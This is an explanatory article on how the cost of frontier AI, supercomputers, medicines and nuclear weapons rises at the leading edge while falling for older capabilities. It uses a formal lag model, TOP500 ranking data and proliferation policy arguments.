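# Expensive leading edge and cheap trailing edge: supercomputers, medicines, nuclear weapons and what they show about AI

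## Two costs that move in opposite directions

In some technologies, the best available performance becomes more expensive to reach with each generation, while what used to be the best becomes cheap enough for many people to have. Supercomputers and medicines have followed this pattern for decades, nuclear weapons have followed it in part, and artificial intelligence appears to be following it now. Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

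The leading edge is the best capability anyone has at a given time, also called the frontier in AI. The trailing edge is capability that was once the best and is still used, though newer work has surpassed it. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more users or makers, whether or not anyone wants it. It is usually called proliferation when the capability can do serious harm, especially when it reaches new states or groups.

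### Three different costs

Arguments about whether a technology is getting cheaper often go wrong because the two sides mean different costs. The cost of setting a new record is the money spent to reach a capability that nobody has reached before. The cost of a fixed capability is the price each year of the same level of performance, such as the 93% accuracy above. The cost of belonging to the leading group is what an organisation must spend to stay near the record over time, including failed attempts, staff, equipment and work on the next generation as well as the product that succeeds.

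An invented example shows how these two costs can move in opposite directions. Suppose engineers rate a machine in points, and each point costs $1 million in the first year. Every year after that, better methods double the number of points a dollar buys. The leading builder triples its budget every year, because each better machine earns enough to justify a bigger one. To join the leading group, a rival must reach half the current record. For every dollar it spends on the finished machine, it spends three more on salaries, prototypes and failed designs.

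| Year | Record (points) | Cost of the record | Cost of a 10-point machine | Yearly cost of belonging to the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 1 | 60 | $30 million | $5 million | $60 million |
| 2 | 360 | $90 million | $2.5 million | $180 million |
| 3 | 2,160 | $270 million | $1.25 million | $540 million |

A workshop with $2 million a year cannot afford a 10-point machine in year 2 but can in year 3. Its lag, the time between the leader and a specified follower reaching the same capability, is three years. By then the record is 216 times higher. Had the leader kept its budget at $10 million, the record would still have risen to 80 points. The price of the old machine falls because technique improves, while the price of the record rises because the leader chooses to spend more. Pilz and colleagues call the workshop's gain the access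 effect. The performance effect is their term for the increase in what any given budget buys. The example overstates the leader's margin in points, since doubling a budget rarely doubles performance, but with diminishing returns the two costs would still move in opposite directions.

The dispute over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, shows how much confusion can arise when people don't distinguish the two costs. DeepSeek put the training cost of its model DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, at about $6 million, and some people compared that figure with the billions that American companies spend. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that $6 million was the cost of training a single model, one that came close to American models seven to ten months older. On this reading, the figure reflects the falling cost of a fixed capability, which Amodei guessed was dropping about fourfold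 a year. If unconfirmed reports were right, DeepSeek's stock of chips had cost on the order of $1 billion, which is much closer to the cost of being in the leading group. Amodei heads Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for American export controls on chips, so the comparison between the companies calls for some caution, but the distinction between the two costs does not depend on that comparison. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, likewise treats the training run as only a small, visible part of the cost of competing at the frontier.

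Amodei also explains why cheaper training has not led companies to spend less on it. A more capable model is worth so much that developers put all the savings into training a better one, spending as much as before or more.

### The three historical cases

A supercomputer is a machine for the largest calculations in science and engineering, such as weather forecasts or simulations of nuclear explosions. The leading edge is the fastest such machine in the world at a given time. The trailing edge is the ordinary cluster, a set of mass-produced computers that a university department or a company links together and runs as one. Both can be measured in operations per second, but the fastest scientific machine may not show the most that any organisation can compute. *Ride the Wave*, an essay on advanced computing, says that the centre of influence in the field has moved from science and engineering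 to the big cloud providers and smartphone companies.

In medicine the leading edge is a newly approved drug that treats a disease better than anything before it. Its developer pays for the research, the trials in patients and the many candidates that fail. The trailing edge is the generic drug, a copy of an approved medicine that another maker sells once patents and exclusivity allow. The generic maker already knows that the substance works and mainly has to show that its version matches the original. The fixed capability is unusually exact because the generic is the same molecule with the same effect. Comparing new drugs with old ones is much harder, since a new cancer treatment and an old blood-pressure tablet have no common scale. The price of an old drug also depends on the law as well as on technique, because a patent can keep a medicine expensive long after rivals have learned to make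 it.

The first atomic bombs, which the United States built in the Manhattan Project and dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, were the leading edge of their day. A state that builds a comparable bomb now is working at the trailing edge, because the leading edge has moved on to advanced arsenals, with far more powerful thermonuclear warheads and the missiles and submarines that carry them. Diffusion here means proliferation, and it has been slow. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) treats nuclear weapons as an exception to a general trend towards faster and wider diffusion, because states found it harder to get fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs, than to get the knowledge. Fissile material is thus a choke point, an input so hard to make or replace that whoever controls it can slow diffusion. The Knight First Amendment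 Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation among the things that control required.

### Training, running and copying an AI model

The AI models behind chatbots are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected units that do simple calculations. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images or sound. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does slightly better. According to the International AI Safety Report, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model with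 selected examples and rewards for good answers.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. Each answer costs very little compared with training, but it still takes computation, and recent models do better when they first work through long chains of intermediate steps. As a result, the cost of running models has split in the same way as the cost of training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price per token (a short piece of text) generally falls, while the cost of running frontier models on standard tests has grown three- to eighteen-fold a year. The cost of these tests rises because a record score takes many more tokens.

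Training an AI model produces a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it for the price of storing and sending it, and the copy works as well as the original. None of the historical cases is quite like this. Building a bomb from a stolen design still requires plutonium, making a drug from its formula requires a factory, and building a supercomputer from its plans requires chips. Running a copied model also requires computers, but far fewer than training it did.

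A follower may therefore acquire a capability without paying even the reduced cost of training it. One route is to use an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run because its developer has published the weights. The developer cannot recall the copies, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can alter the model and pass it on beyond the developer's sight or influence. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that open-weight models lag the frontier by six months to a year. A follower could also steal a model. The International AI Safety Report reported no confirmed public case up to December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A third route is distillation, in which a follower imitates a model from the outside by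 training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

Many people use advanced AI without possessing it. They send questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor the questions and refuse to answer them. This kind of access can spread widely while the developer keeps control of the model.

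### The questions for AI, and the evidence on them

Each cost relates to a different worry about AI. Concentration is the worry that the rising cost of setting records, and of being in the leading group, will leave the best AI in the hands of a few companies and states. Proliferation is the worry that a dangerous capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, will soon reach people who would use it. The remaining question, control, is whether governments and developers can slow that spread, and for how long.

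In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner links control to the two costs by separating "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to follow the largest training projects has only a few organisations to watch. A government that wants to keep one dangerous level of capability out of reach has to watch more and more organisations as that level gets cheaper. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology did not. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, reaches a similar view using an economic model in which export controls and similar measures gain limited time but may not contain AI permanently.

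The evidence on these questions is of very different kinds. A formal model shows what follows if its assumptions hold. Pilz and colleagues first assume that actors keep their budgets constant, share equally in every efficiency gain and can use only the models they train themselves, then explain how reality differs. Rankings such as the list of the 500 fastest computers use measurements instead of assumptions, but they cover one kind of performance and only the machines whose owners submit results. Reported costs depend on which expenses are counted, as the $6 million and $1 billion figures for DeepSeek show, and the organisations that hold the data often have a stake in the totals.

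A change in the law allows a before-and-after comparison, although other things change in the same years. An experiment can isolate one obstacle, such as whether newcomers can design a bomb on paper, but only by leaving out the others. Comparative history covers all the obstacles together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. According to the review, scholars in the field acknowledge that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, that there may be only one case, and that the records may be biased. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

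AI models can be observed directly, without an analogy, but this requires good tests. The International AI Safety Report warns that models often do better in tests than in real use. The choice of measure can also determine whether cheaper models appear to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes earlier work by the same researchers in which models trained on a constant budget eventually caught up with the frontier. The measures in that work had an upper bound, like a test with a maximum score, and leading models close to the bound can barely improve their scores. A measure without an upper bound may not show any catching up.

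### The problem of choosing cases that fit

Supercomputers, medicines and nuclear weapons share a weakness as evidence. They come to mind as parallels for AI because they seem to show an expensive leading edge and a cheaper trailing edge. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome the study is meant to explain.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how studying only fast-growing countries can mislead. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries grew quickly had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over organised labour, and many scholars inferred that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth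 between 1960 and 1982. Repression and growth went together among a handful of East Asian countries, but not in the wider set, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often.

The same mistake is possible here, because three technologies that fit the pattern cannot show how common it is or that AI has to follow it. Some capabilities never became cheap after someone first paid to reach them. Supersonic passenger travel ended when the airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and nobody landed on the Moon for half a century after the last Apollo mission in 1972.

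Geddes does allow that researchers can use a sample of this kind to explain differences among its cases, and these three differ a great deal. Companies routinely copy old medicines, while few states have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first ones. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, remarks that disputes about such bias sometimes stall because people disagree about the dependent variable. The choice of variable matters for AI. The three cases cannot test whether old capability gets cheaper, but if the dependent variable is how far and how fast a capability spreads, they can at least suggest what speeds up or slows its spread.

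Three cases are still few, and others would point to other conclusions. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases and found that some are much less reliable than others. *How powerful AIs get cheap*, an essay on the falling cost of AI, argues that cryptography is a better parallel. The US government kept a near-monopoly on it for over thirty years and lost it once personal computers could run strong encryption. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks the right parallel depends on the AI in question. International controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, takes substantial resources and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. This description fits leading-edge AI much better than a model that anyone can download.

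## A formal model of who reaches a capability, and when

The simplest account of how a technology spreads is that people get a capability once they can afford to make it. Pilz and colleagues turned that idea into a short formal model of AI training. They distinguish an AI model's performance, which is a direct measurement such as its accuracy on a set of photographs, from its capabilities, which are the problems it can solve in practice. Performance improves smoothly as developers spend more on training, but a capability can appear abruptly once performance passes a certain level.

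### From money to performance

A developer who invests i dollars in training gets a number of operations, b:

b = f_h(i)

The function f_h is the price performance of hardware, or how much computation the money buys. That computation produces an AI model with performance p:

p = f_a(b)

The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance the training method gets out of the computation. Substituting for b gives performance directly from money:

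p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Engineers design chips that do more operations per dollar, and researchers find training methods that need fewer operations. The same investment therefore yields better performance each year, which is called the performance effect.

The access effect follows from it if performance rises steadily with investment, without jumps. If $1 million buys a score of 60 on some test this year and 70 next year, some amount below $1 million must be enough for a score of 60 next year. On a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, both effects appear as one curve moving upwards and to the left.

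Pilz and colleagues apply this to large investors who push the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with small ones. All of them want some "Capability X", which requires a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach X first, then the companies, and eventually the individuals and academic groups. By that time the large investors are well past X, because the same improvements helped them too. At any date, performance rises with spending along the same curve for everyone, so whoever spends most has the best AI model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, makes the same point about developers with a tenth of their rivals' computation. It argues that an improvement that helps both sides equally leaves the gap at tenfold.

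The reasoning comes, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). In that paper, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe asked whether AI that learns from fewer examples would help firms with little data to catch up. They derived both effects and concluded that it might not. They also showed that the form of the improvement matters. Suppose one firm has 1,000 examples and another has 100,000. The larger firm stays ahead in either case, but a method worth an extra 10,000 examples to each cuts the ratio between them from 100 to 10, while one that makes every example ten times as useful leaves it at 100. For computation, researchers usually assume that improvements multiply what each firm has, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains.

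### How long the follower waits

Pilz and colleagues give no formula for the follower's wait, but a simple one follows if the cost of a fixed capability falls at a steady rate. The formula is this reference's own. Suppose the leader spends a budget B to reach a new capability today, and the follower has R times less, or B/R. If the cost of that capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is B/g^t. The follower can afford it when B/g^t = B/R, which means g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives:

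lag in years = ln R / ln g

With R = 100 and g = 3, the lag is 4.605 / 1.099, or about 4.2 years. The workshop in the earlier invented example had a fifth of the leader's budget, and its costs halved every year. Its lag under the formula is 2.3 years, which rounds up to three because the example used whole years.

| Follower's budget | Cost halves each year (g = 2) | Cost falls to a third (g = 3) | Cost falls to a tenth (g = 10) |
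|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's (R = 10) | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| A hundredth (R = 100) | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| A thousandth (R = 1,000) | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Large differences in budget have a fairly small effect on the lag. At g = 3, a follower with a thousandth of the leader's budget waits only 2.1 years longer than one with a hundredth. The lag is more sensitive to g, which nobody knows well. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. For R = 100, the lag is 4.2 years at the lowest estimate and 1.1 years at the highest, not counting the effect of cheaper chips.

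The formula also holds budgets constant, but real budgets grow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in AI hardware investment at roughly 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. If the follower's budget grew that fast and g were 3, the two rates would multiply to 7.5, and the lag on today's capability would fall from 4.2 years to 2.3. If only the leader's budget grew, that lag would still be 4.2 years, but the follower would fall further behind on later capabilities. After five years, the leader would be spending almost 10,000 times as much as the follower, who would need another 8.4 years to match what the leader could do then.

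These lags are not forecasts, because Pilz and colleagues fitted no data and describe their curves as "merely conceptual". The model still refutes the common inference that cheaper training must close the gap between leaders and followers, and it identifies what someone would have to measure to predict dates. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate how many AI models will exceed legal thresholds for training computation by the end of 2028. Theirs is a forecast that events can prove wrong, unlike Pilz and colleagues' curves, which have no numbers to test.

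### Performance ceilings

Performance sometimes stops improving, or further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a voice control with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognizing rare words. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, better efficiency barely helps them, while followers keep getting closer.

Diminishing returns can have a similar result without a sharp ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000. It measures both by loss, a score for how badly an AI model predicts text. The difference in loss grows at first and then shrinks towards zero. Under the paper's formula, it peaks a little over three years after the two developers start level, or after about ten years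 with an older estimate of how quickly returns diminish.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* proves that when two training budgets grow at different steady rates, the gap in the measure eventually closes if the measure has an upper bound. Without a bound, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation.

However, a system can keep becoming more valuable even as its score approaches the maximum. Tucker and colleagues consider a system that does a task correctly 99% of the time, and so completes 99 tasks on average before its first error. At 99.9% it completes 999. The score has risen by less than one point, but the system is about ten times as good for anyone who needs long unbroken runs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* imagines two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code every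 few hours and only wants each piece to be right, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible and will keep benefiting from the best model available.

### Unequal gains and unequal rewards

The equations use the same f_a for everyone, but developers keep some of their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods seem to matter more below the frontier than at it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of differences in performance at the frontier to computation.

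Even published methods may help large developers more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the new experiments and a survey of other work could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Over eleven years, the first estimate gives a g of about 2.5 and the second a g of at most 1.5. With R = 100 and constant chip prices, the lag would be five years at the higher rate and more than eleven at the lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026)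 considers an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help a developer at all unless it has enough computation to use them.

The formula leaves out what followers learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's methods, and that absorbs less as the gap closes. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind owes 81% of its initial progress to the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it would have less and less to learn. The present lag can therefore understate how long a follower would take to reach the leader's current level.

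A follower may reach a capability on schedule and still earn very little from it. In algorithmic trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better system may win everything, and efficiency gains that leave the ranking unchanged do not affect who wins. A leader can also keep its customers after losing its performance advantage, for instance by building AI into products that are hard to switch away from.

Money is the only input in the equations. If a developer cannot get the chips, skilled staff or data that training requires, a larger budget does not shorten the lag, and the formula cannot predict when the developer will reach the capability.

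### Making a capability again and copying it

The formal model counts only capabilities that people train themselves, so the formula gives the time until a follower can reproduce a capability independently. Followers can get a copy sooner if a developer publishes a model's weights, which gives the capability to everyone with suitable hardware that day, whatever R and g are. Theft does the same for whoever receives the stolen file. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier, though the gap in real use may be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models to particular tests. Pilz and colleagues treat the lag before a dangerous capability spreads as society's time to prepare, and early publication can remove most of that time.

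Much of what followers do falls between making and copying. They can rebuild a rival's method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Rebuilding saves the cost of inventing the method, but the follower still has to pay for training. Distillation also saves part of the training. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap in computation by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the follower's training cost to a fifth, an R of 10 would in effect become 2, and with g = 3 the lag would fall from 2.1 years to about 0.6.

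The student is usually weaker than its teacher. DeepSeek's R1 model scored about 72% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

### The assumptions in the three historical cases

Nuclear weapons fit the model's assumption that each actor has to make the capability itself. The assumption about money fails because a state cannot simply buy fissile material, so we cannot use R and g to predict when it will have enough, whatever their values. The model also assumes that everyone who can afford a capability wants it, which is doubtful for nuclear weapons.

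A generic drug is an exact fixed capability, but its maker copies somebody else's molecule. A patent can also set the lag, regardless of anyone's budget. The assumption that efficiency rises fails for new drugs too, which have become more expensive to develop.

Supercomputers fit the model best. Money buys operations per second, leaders and followers benefit from the same advances in chips, and nobody can copy a machine like a file. However, the assumption of constant budgets fails, and governments have at times restricted who may buy the fastest computers. The usual ranking counts operations per second regardless of their scientific value, so f_a has little effect on it. One can estimate the lag by finding the year in which the lowest-ranked machine on today's list would have ranked first.

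## Ranked measurements: the gap between the first and last of the 500 fastest computers

This estimate is possible because of the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest computers whose owners or makers submit a result, published every June and November since 1993. Hans Meuer, of the University of Mannheim in Germany, had earlier published yearly counts of supercomputers by manufacturer. TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* says those counts were no longer useful by 1993, partly because the slowest and fastest models differed so much in performance. TOP500's *No. 1 system in June 1993* says Meuer and Erich Strohmaier therefore gave up on a fixed definition of a supercomputer and decided to count any of the 500 fastest machines at the time.

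A machine's place depends on one test, called Linpack. The founders chose it because no other test had results for nearly all the machines they wanted to rank. The computer solves n equations with n unknowns, where almost every unknown appears in every equation. It eliminates the unknowns one by one, which takes about (2/3)n³ + 2n² additions and multiplications on numbers with around 16 significant digits. Dividing by the running time gives the score:

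score = ((2/3)n³ + 2n²) / time in seconds

Solving a million equations takes about 6.7 × 10^17 operations. A machine that finishes in ten minutes averages 1.1 × 10^15 operations a second, or 1.1 petaflop/s. (A gigaflop/s is a billion operations a second, and the teraflop/s, petaflop/s and exaflop/s are each a thousand times larger than the unit before.) Operators choose the number of equations, n, and usually pick a value large enough to keep every processor busy.

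The list ranks computers by this measured speed, not by their theoretical maximum, and the choice of measure can change which computer comes first. In June 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine ranked first with 2.198 exaflop/s, ahead of El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 1.809. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives El Capitan a slightly higher theoretical maximum, 2.82 exaflop/s compared with 2.74 for LineShine.

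### From eight years to more than fifteen

The lag between first and last place is the time from the listing of a No. 1 machine's score to the first list on which the 500th machine scored higher.

| Score of the No. 1 machine | Machine | First reached | Last place first above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.7 gigaflop/s | CM-5 (US) | June 1993 | June 2001 (67.8 gigaflop/s) | 8 years |
| 1.068 teraflop/s | ASCI Red (US) | June 1997 | June 2005 (1.17 teraflop/s) | 8 years |
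| 7.226 teraflop/s | ASCI White (US) | June 2001 | June 2008 (9.0 teraflop/s) | 7 years |
| 35.86 teraflop/s | Earth Simulator (Japan) | June 2002 | June 2011 (40.1 teraflop/s) | 9 years |
| 1.026 petaflop/s | Roadrunner (US) | June 2008 | November 2019 (1.142 petaflop/s) | 11.4 years |
| 2.566 petaflop/s | Tianhe-1A (China) | November 2010 | June 2026 (2.66 petaflop/s) | 15.6 years |
| 8.162 petaflop/s | K computer (Japan) | June 2011 | Not by November 2026 (2.857 petaflop/s) | Over 15.4 years |

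Two of these dates were close calls. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was the first machine to pass one petaflop/s. In June 2019 all 500 machines were above that mark, but the entry level (the score of the last-placed machine) was 1.022 petaflop/s (TOP500, 2019), just short of Roadrunner's 1.026. The entry level passed Roadrunner's score five months later. Tianhe-1A's date is uncertain because of rounding. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) gives the November 2025 entry level as 2.57 petaflop/s, which is also what Tianhe-1A's score of 2.566 rounds to. Counting that list as the crossing would make the lag 15 years instead of 15.6.

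The entry level of the list has not yet reached the K computer's score, so the lag is still growing. Between November 2019 and November 2026 the entry level rose by about 14% a year. At that rate it will reach the K computer's score around 2034, 23 years after the K computer set it.

Even so, later machines can match an old record with far less power. KAIROS, a machine at the University of Toulouse, ranked only 445th in June 2026 but scored three times as much as Roadrunner. It used 46 kilowatts, while Roadrunner needed about 2,300.

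Most people cannot afford even the last computer on the list, whose owner is one of the 500 best-equipped organisations to have submitted a result. Buyers with less money wait longer for the same performance. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the June 2026 list, has 14,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips and scores 561 petaflop/s, or 39 teraflop/s per chip. One chip, at around $30,000, does as many operations a second as the Earth Simulator. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, twenty years after the Earth Simulator took first place. However, the chip has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so it cannot hold the problems that fitted into the Earth Simulator's 10 terabytes.

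### Why the lag lengthened

The lag between first and last place depends on how far the top score exceeds the entry level (the score of the 500th computer) and how fast that entry level rises.

| Period | Yearly growth of first place | Yearly growth of last place | Ratio of first to last at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2001 | 82% | 89% | 107 |
| June 2001 to June 2008 | 103% | 101% | 114 |
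| June 2008 to November 2019 | 55% | 53% | 130 |
| November 2019 to November 2026 | 47% | 14% | 770 |

The ratio was about 140 in June 1993, nearly the same as in 2019. It was much higher in some of the years between, for example about 350 in June 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 first took the lead. The rest of the list then gained on Tianhe-2, which stayed in first place without getting faster, as R&D World's *A Look Back at Top #1 Systems on the TOP500 List* (2015) noted when the machine ranked first for the fifth consecutive time.

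Slower growth throughout the list, rather than a runaway leader, therefore lengthened the lag from eight years to eleven. Performance in last place takes about seven years to grow by a factor of 114 if it doubles every year, and eleven if it grows by 53% a year.

Chips are a large part of the explanation. Until about 2005, smaller transistors let manufacturers raise a processor's clock speed without making it hotter. After that, most of the extra speed had to come from putting several processor cores on one chip. Performance on the list kept growing quickly for a few more years because Linpack divides easily among cores. TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) reports that by June 2008, 283 of the 500 machines had quad-core processors and the entry level had risen from 5.9 to 9.0 teraflop/s in six months. In the six months to November 2026, the entry level rose by 7%.

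More recent gains have come largely from accelerators, chips such as graphics processors that do many simple operations at once. They do more computation per watt, but programs written for ordinary processors must be adapted to use them, sometimes at great expense. A national laboratory buying a machine for hundreds of millions of dollars can budget for this more easily than an engineering firm with decades of old code. The number of machines on the list with accelerators rose from 145 in November 2019 to 276 in June 2026, when eight of the top ten had them. This may help explain why performance at the top of the list has kept growing at nearly its old rate while performance in last place has not.

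Owners also replace their machines less often. In November 2003 the machine in last place had ranked 290th six months earlier, so about 210 new machines had entered above it. At that pace, the whole list would turn over in 14 months. ServeTheHome's *Top500 November 2019 Our New Systems Analysis* (2019) counted 102 new machines, enough to replace the list in two and a half years. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) reported 45 in November 2025, and there were 27 in November 2026. At 27 per list, a machine would stay for more than nine years on average. TOP500 (2026) calls 27 the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The top ten did not change on that list.

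Slow chip improvement and slow replacement are hard to separate as causes, because owners have less reason to buy a new machine that is only a little better than the old one. When few owners buy, the entry level hardly rises. Competition for hardware may have added to the delay. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the November list, reports the organisers' view that growth has shifted to "AI factories", the large data centres that train and run AI models.

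Part of the change since 2019 comes from who submits results. In November 2019, China had 227 machines on the list, and HPCwire's *Top500* (2019) notes that most of them belonged to internet and cloud companies. Chinese owners then largely stopped submitting. By November 2026, China had 18 machines and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). With few new Chinese machines pushing older ones off the list, the entry level rises more slowly.

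The June 2026 scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. If Chinese owners had submitted another 200 machines, all faster than the one in last place, last place would have gone to a machine that actually ranked about 300th, with roughly 5 petaflop/s instead of 2.66. The ratio of first to last would have been about 440 instead of 830. That is still more than three times the 2019 ratio, so the missing Chinese machines can account for some of the widening but probably not all of it.

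### Clusters of ordinary parts

For the industry's first two decades, supercomputers were custom machines. The Cray-1, which Seymour Cray's company began delivering in 1976, had its own processor design, hand-wired circuits and a built-in cooling system. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado paid $8.9 million for one in 1977, or about $46 million in 2024 dollars.

In 1994, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker tried a much cheaper approach at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They connected 16 Intel 486 processors, the kind found in office computers, with standard Ethernet cables and ran them on Linux, a free operating system. The project, called Beowulf, aimed to build a machine for a single research group for under $50,000. A program on such a cluster has to split its work into pieces, and the computers exchange results over the network. Because an ordinary network is far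 slower than the wiring inside a custom machine, a cluster suits problems whose pieces can run mostly on their own and works badly when every piece constantly needs data from the others.

By 1996, groups at Los Alamos and the California Institute of Technology had each spent about $50,000 on a 16-processor cluster that could sustain around one gigaflop/s in a gravity simulation, compared with the Cray-1's theoretical maximum of 0.16 gigaflop/s. Clusters entered the TOP500 in 1997, when a network of 100 workstations at Berkeley ranked 344th. In 2003, seven of the top ten machines were clusters.

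One of those seven belonged to Virginia Tech, a university with no previous record in the field. In 2003 its staff bought 1,100 Apple Power Mac G5 desktop computers and connected them with a fast commercial network. Student volunteers helped assemble the cluster, which the university called System X. It cost $5.2 million, not counting the volunteers' labour, and reached third place with 10.28 teraflop/s. The Earth Simulator, in first place, was three and a half times as fast and had cost the Japanese government $350 million to $400 million.

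| Machine | Year | Price | Speed | Price per gigaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1977 | $8.9 million | 0.16 gigaflop/s (theoretical) | $55 million |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | $350–400 million | 35.86 teraflop/s | About $10,000 |
| System X | 2003 | $5.2 million | 10.28 teraflop/s | $506 |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | $100 million | 1.026 petaflop/s | $97 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | $600 million | 1.742 exaflop/s | $0.34 |

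System X's cheap parts let Virginia Tech keep up with the national laboratories, but only for a short time. By November 2008 the list's entry level was 12.6 teraflop/s, too high for a machine with System X's original score. The laboratories had also begun to use mass-produced parts, in far greater numbers. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* describes how Roadrunner combined AMD server processors with chips derived from the one in Sony's PlayStation 3 games console. Oil IT Journal's *TOP500—Department of Energy's 'Roadrunner' breaks petaflop* (2008) put Roadrunner's price at $100 million, though other reports at the time went as high as $133 million. In the terms of Pilz and colleagues, clusters of mass-produced parts had an access effect for Virginia Tech and a performance effect for Los Alamos.

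The price of the fastest computer has risen much more slowly than its speed. Allowing for inflation, El Capitan cost about 13 times as much as the Cray-1 and is some ten billion times as fast. The next American machines are in a similar price range. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that the US Department of Energy is getting two from AMD under a $1 billion deal, and that the first entered the November 2026 list at number 14. El Capitan also draws about 30 megawatts during the test, and a year of electricity at that level would cost around $18 million at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour.

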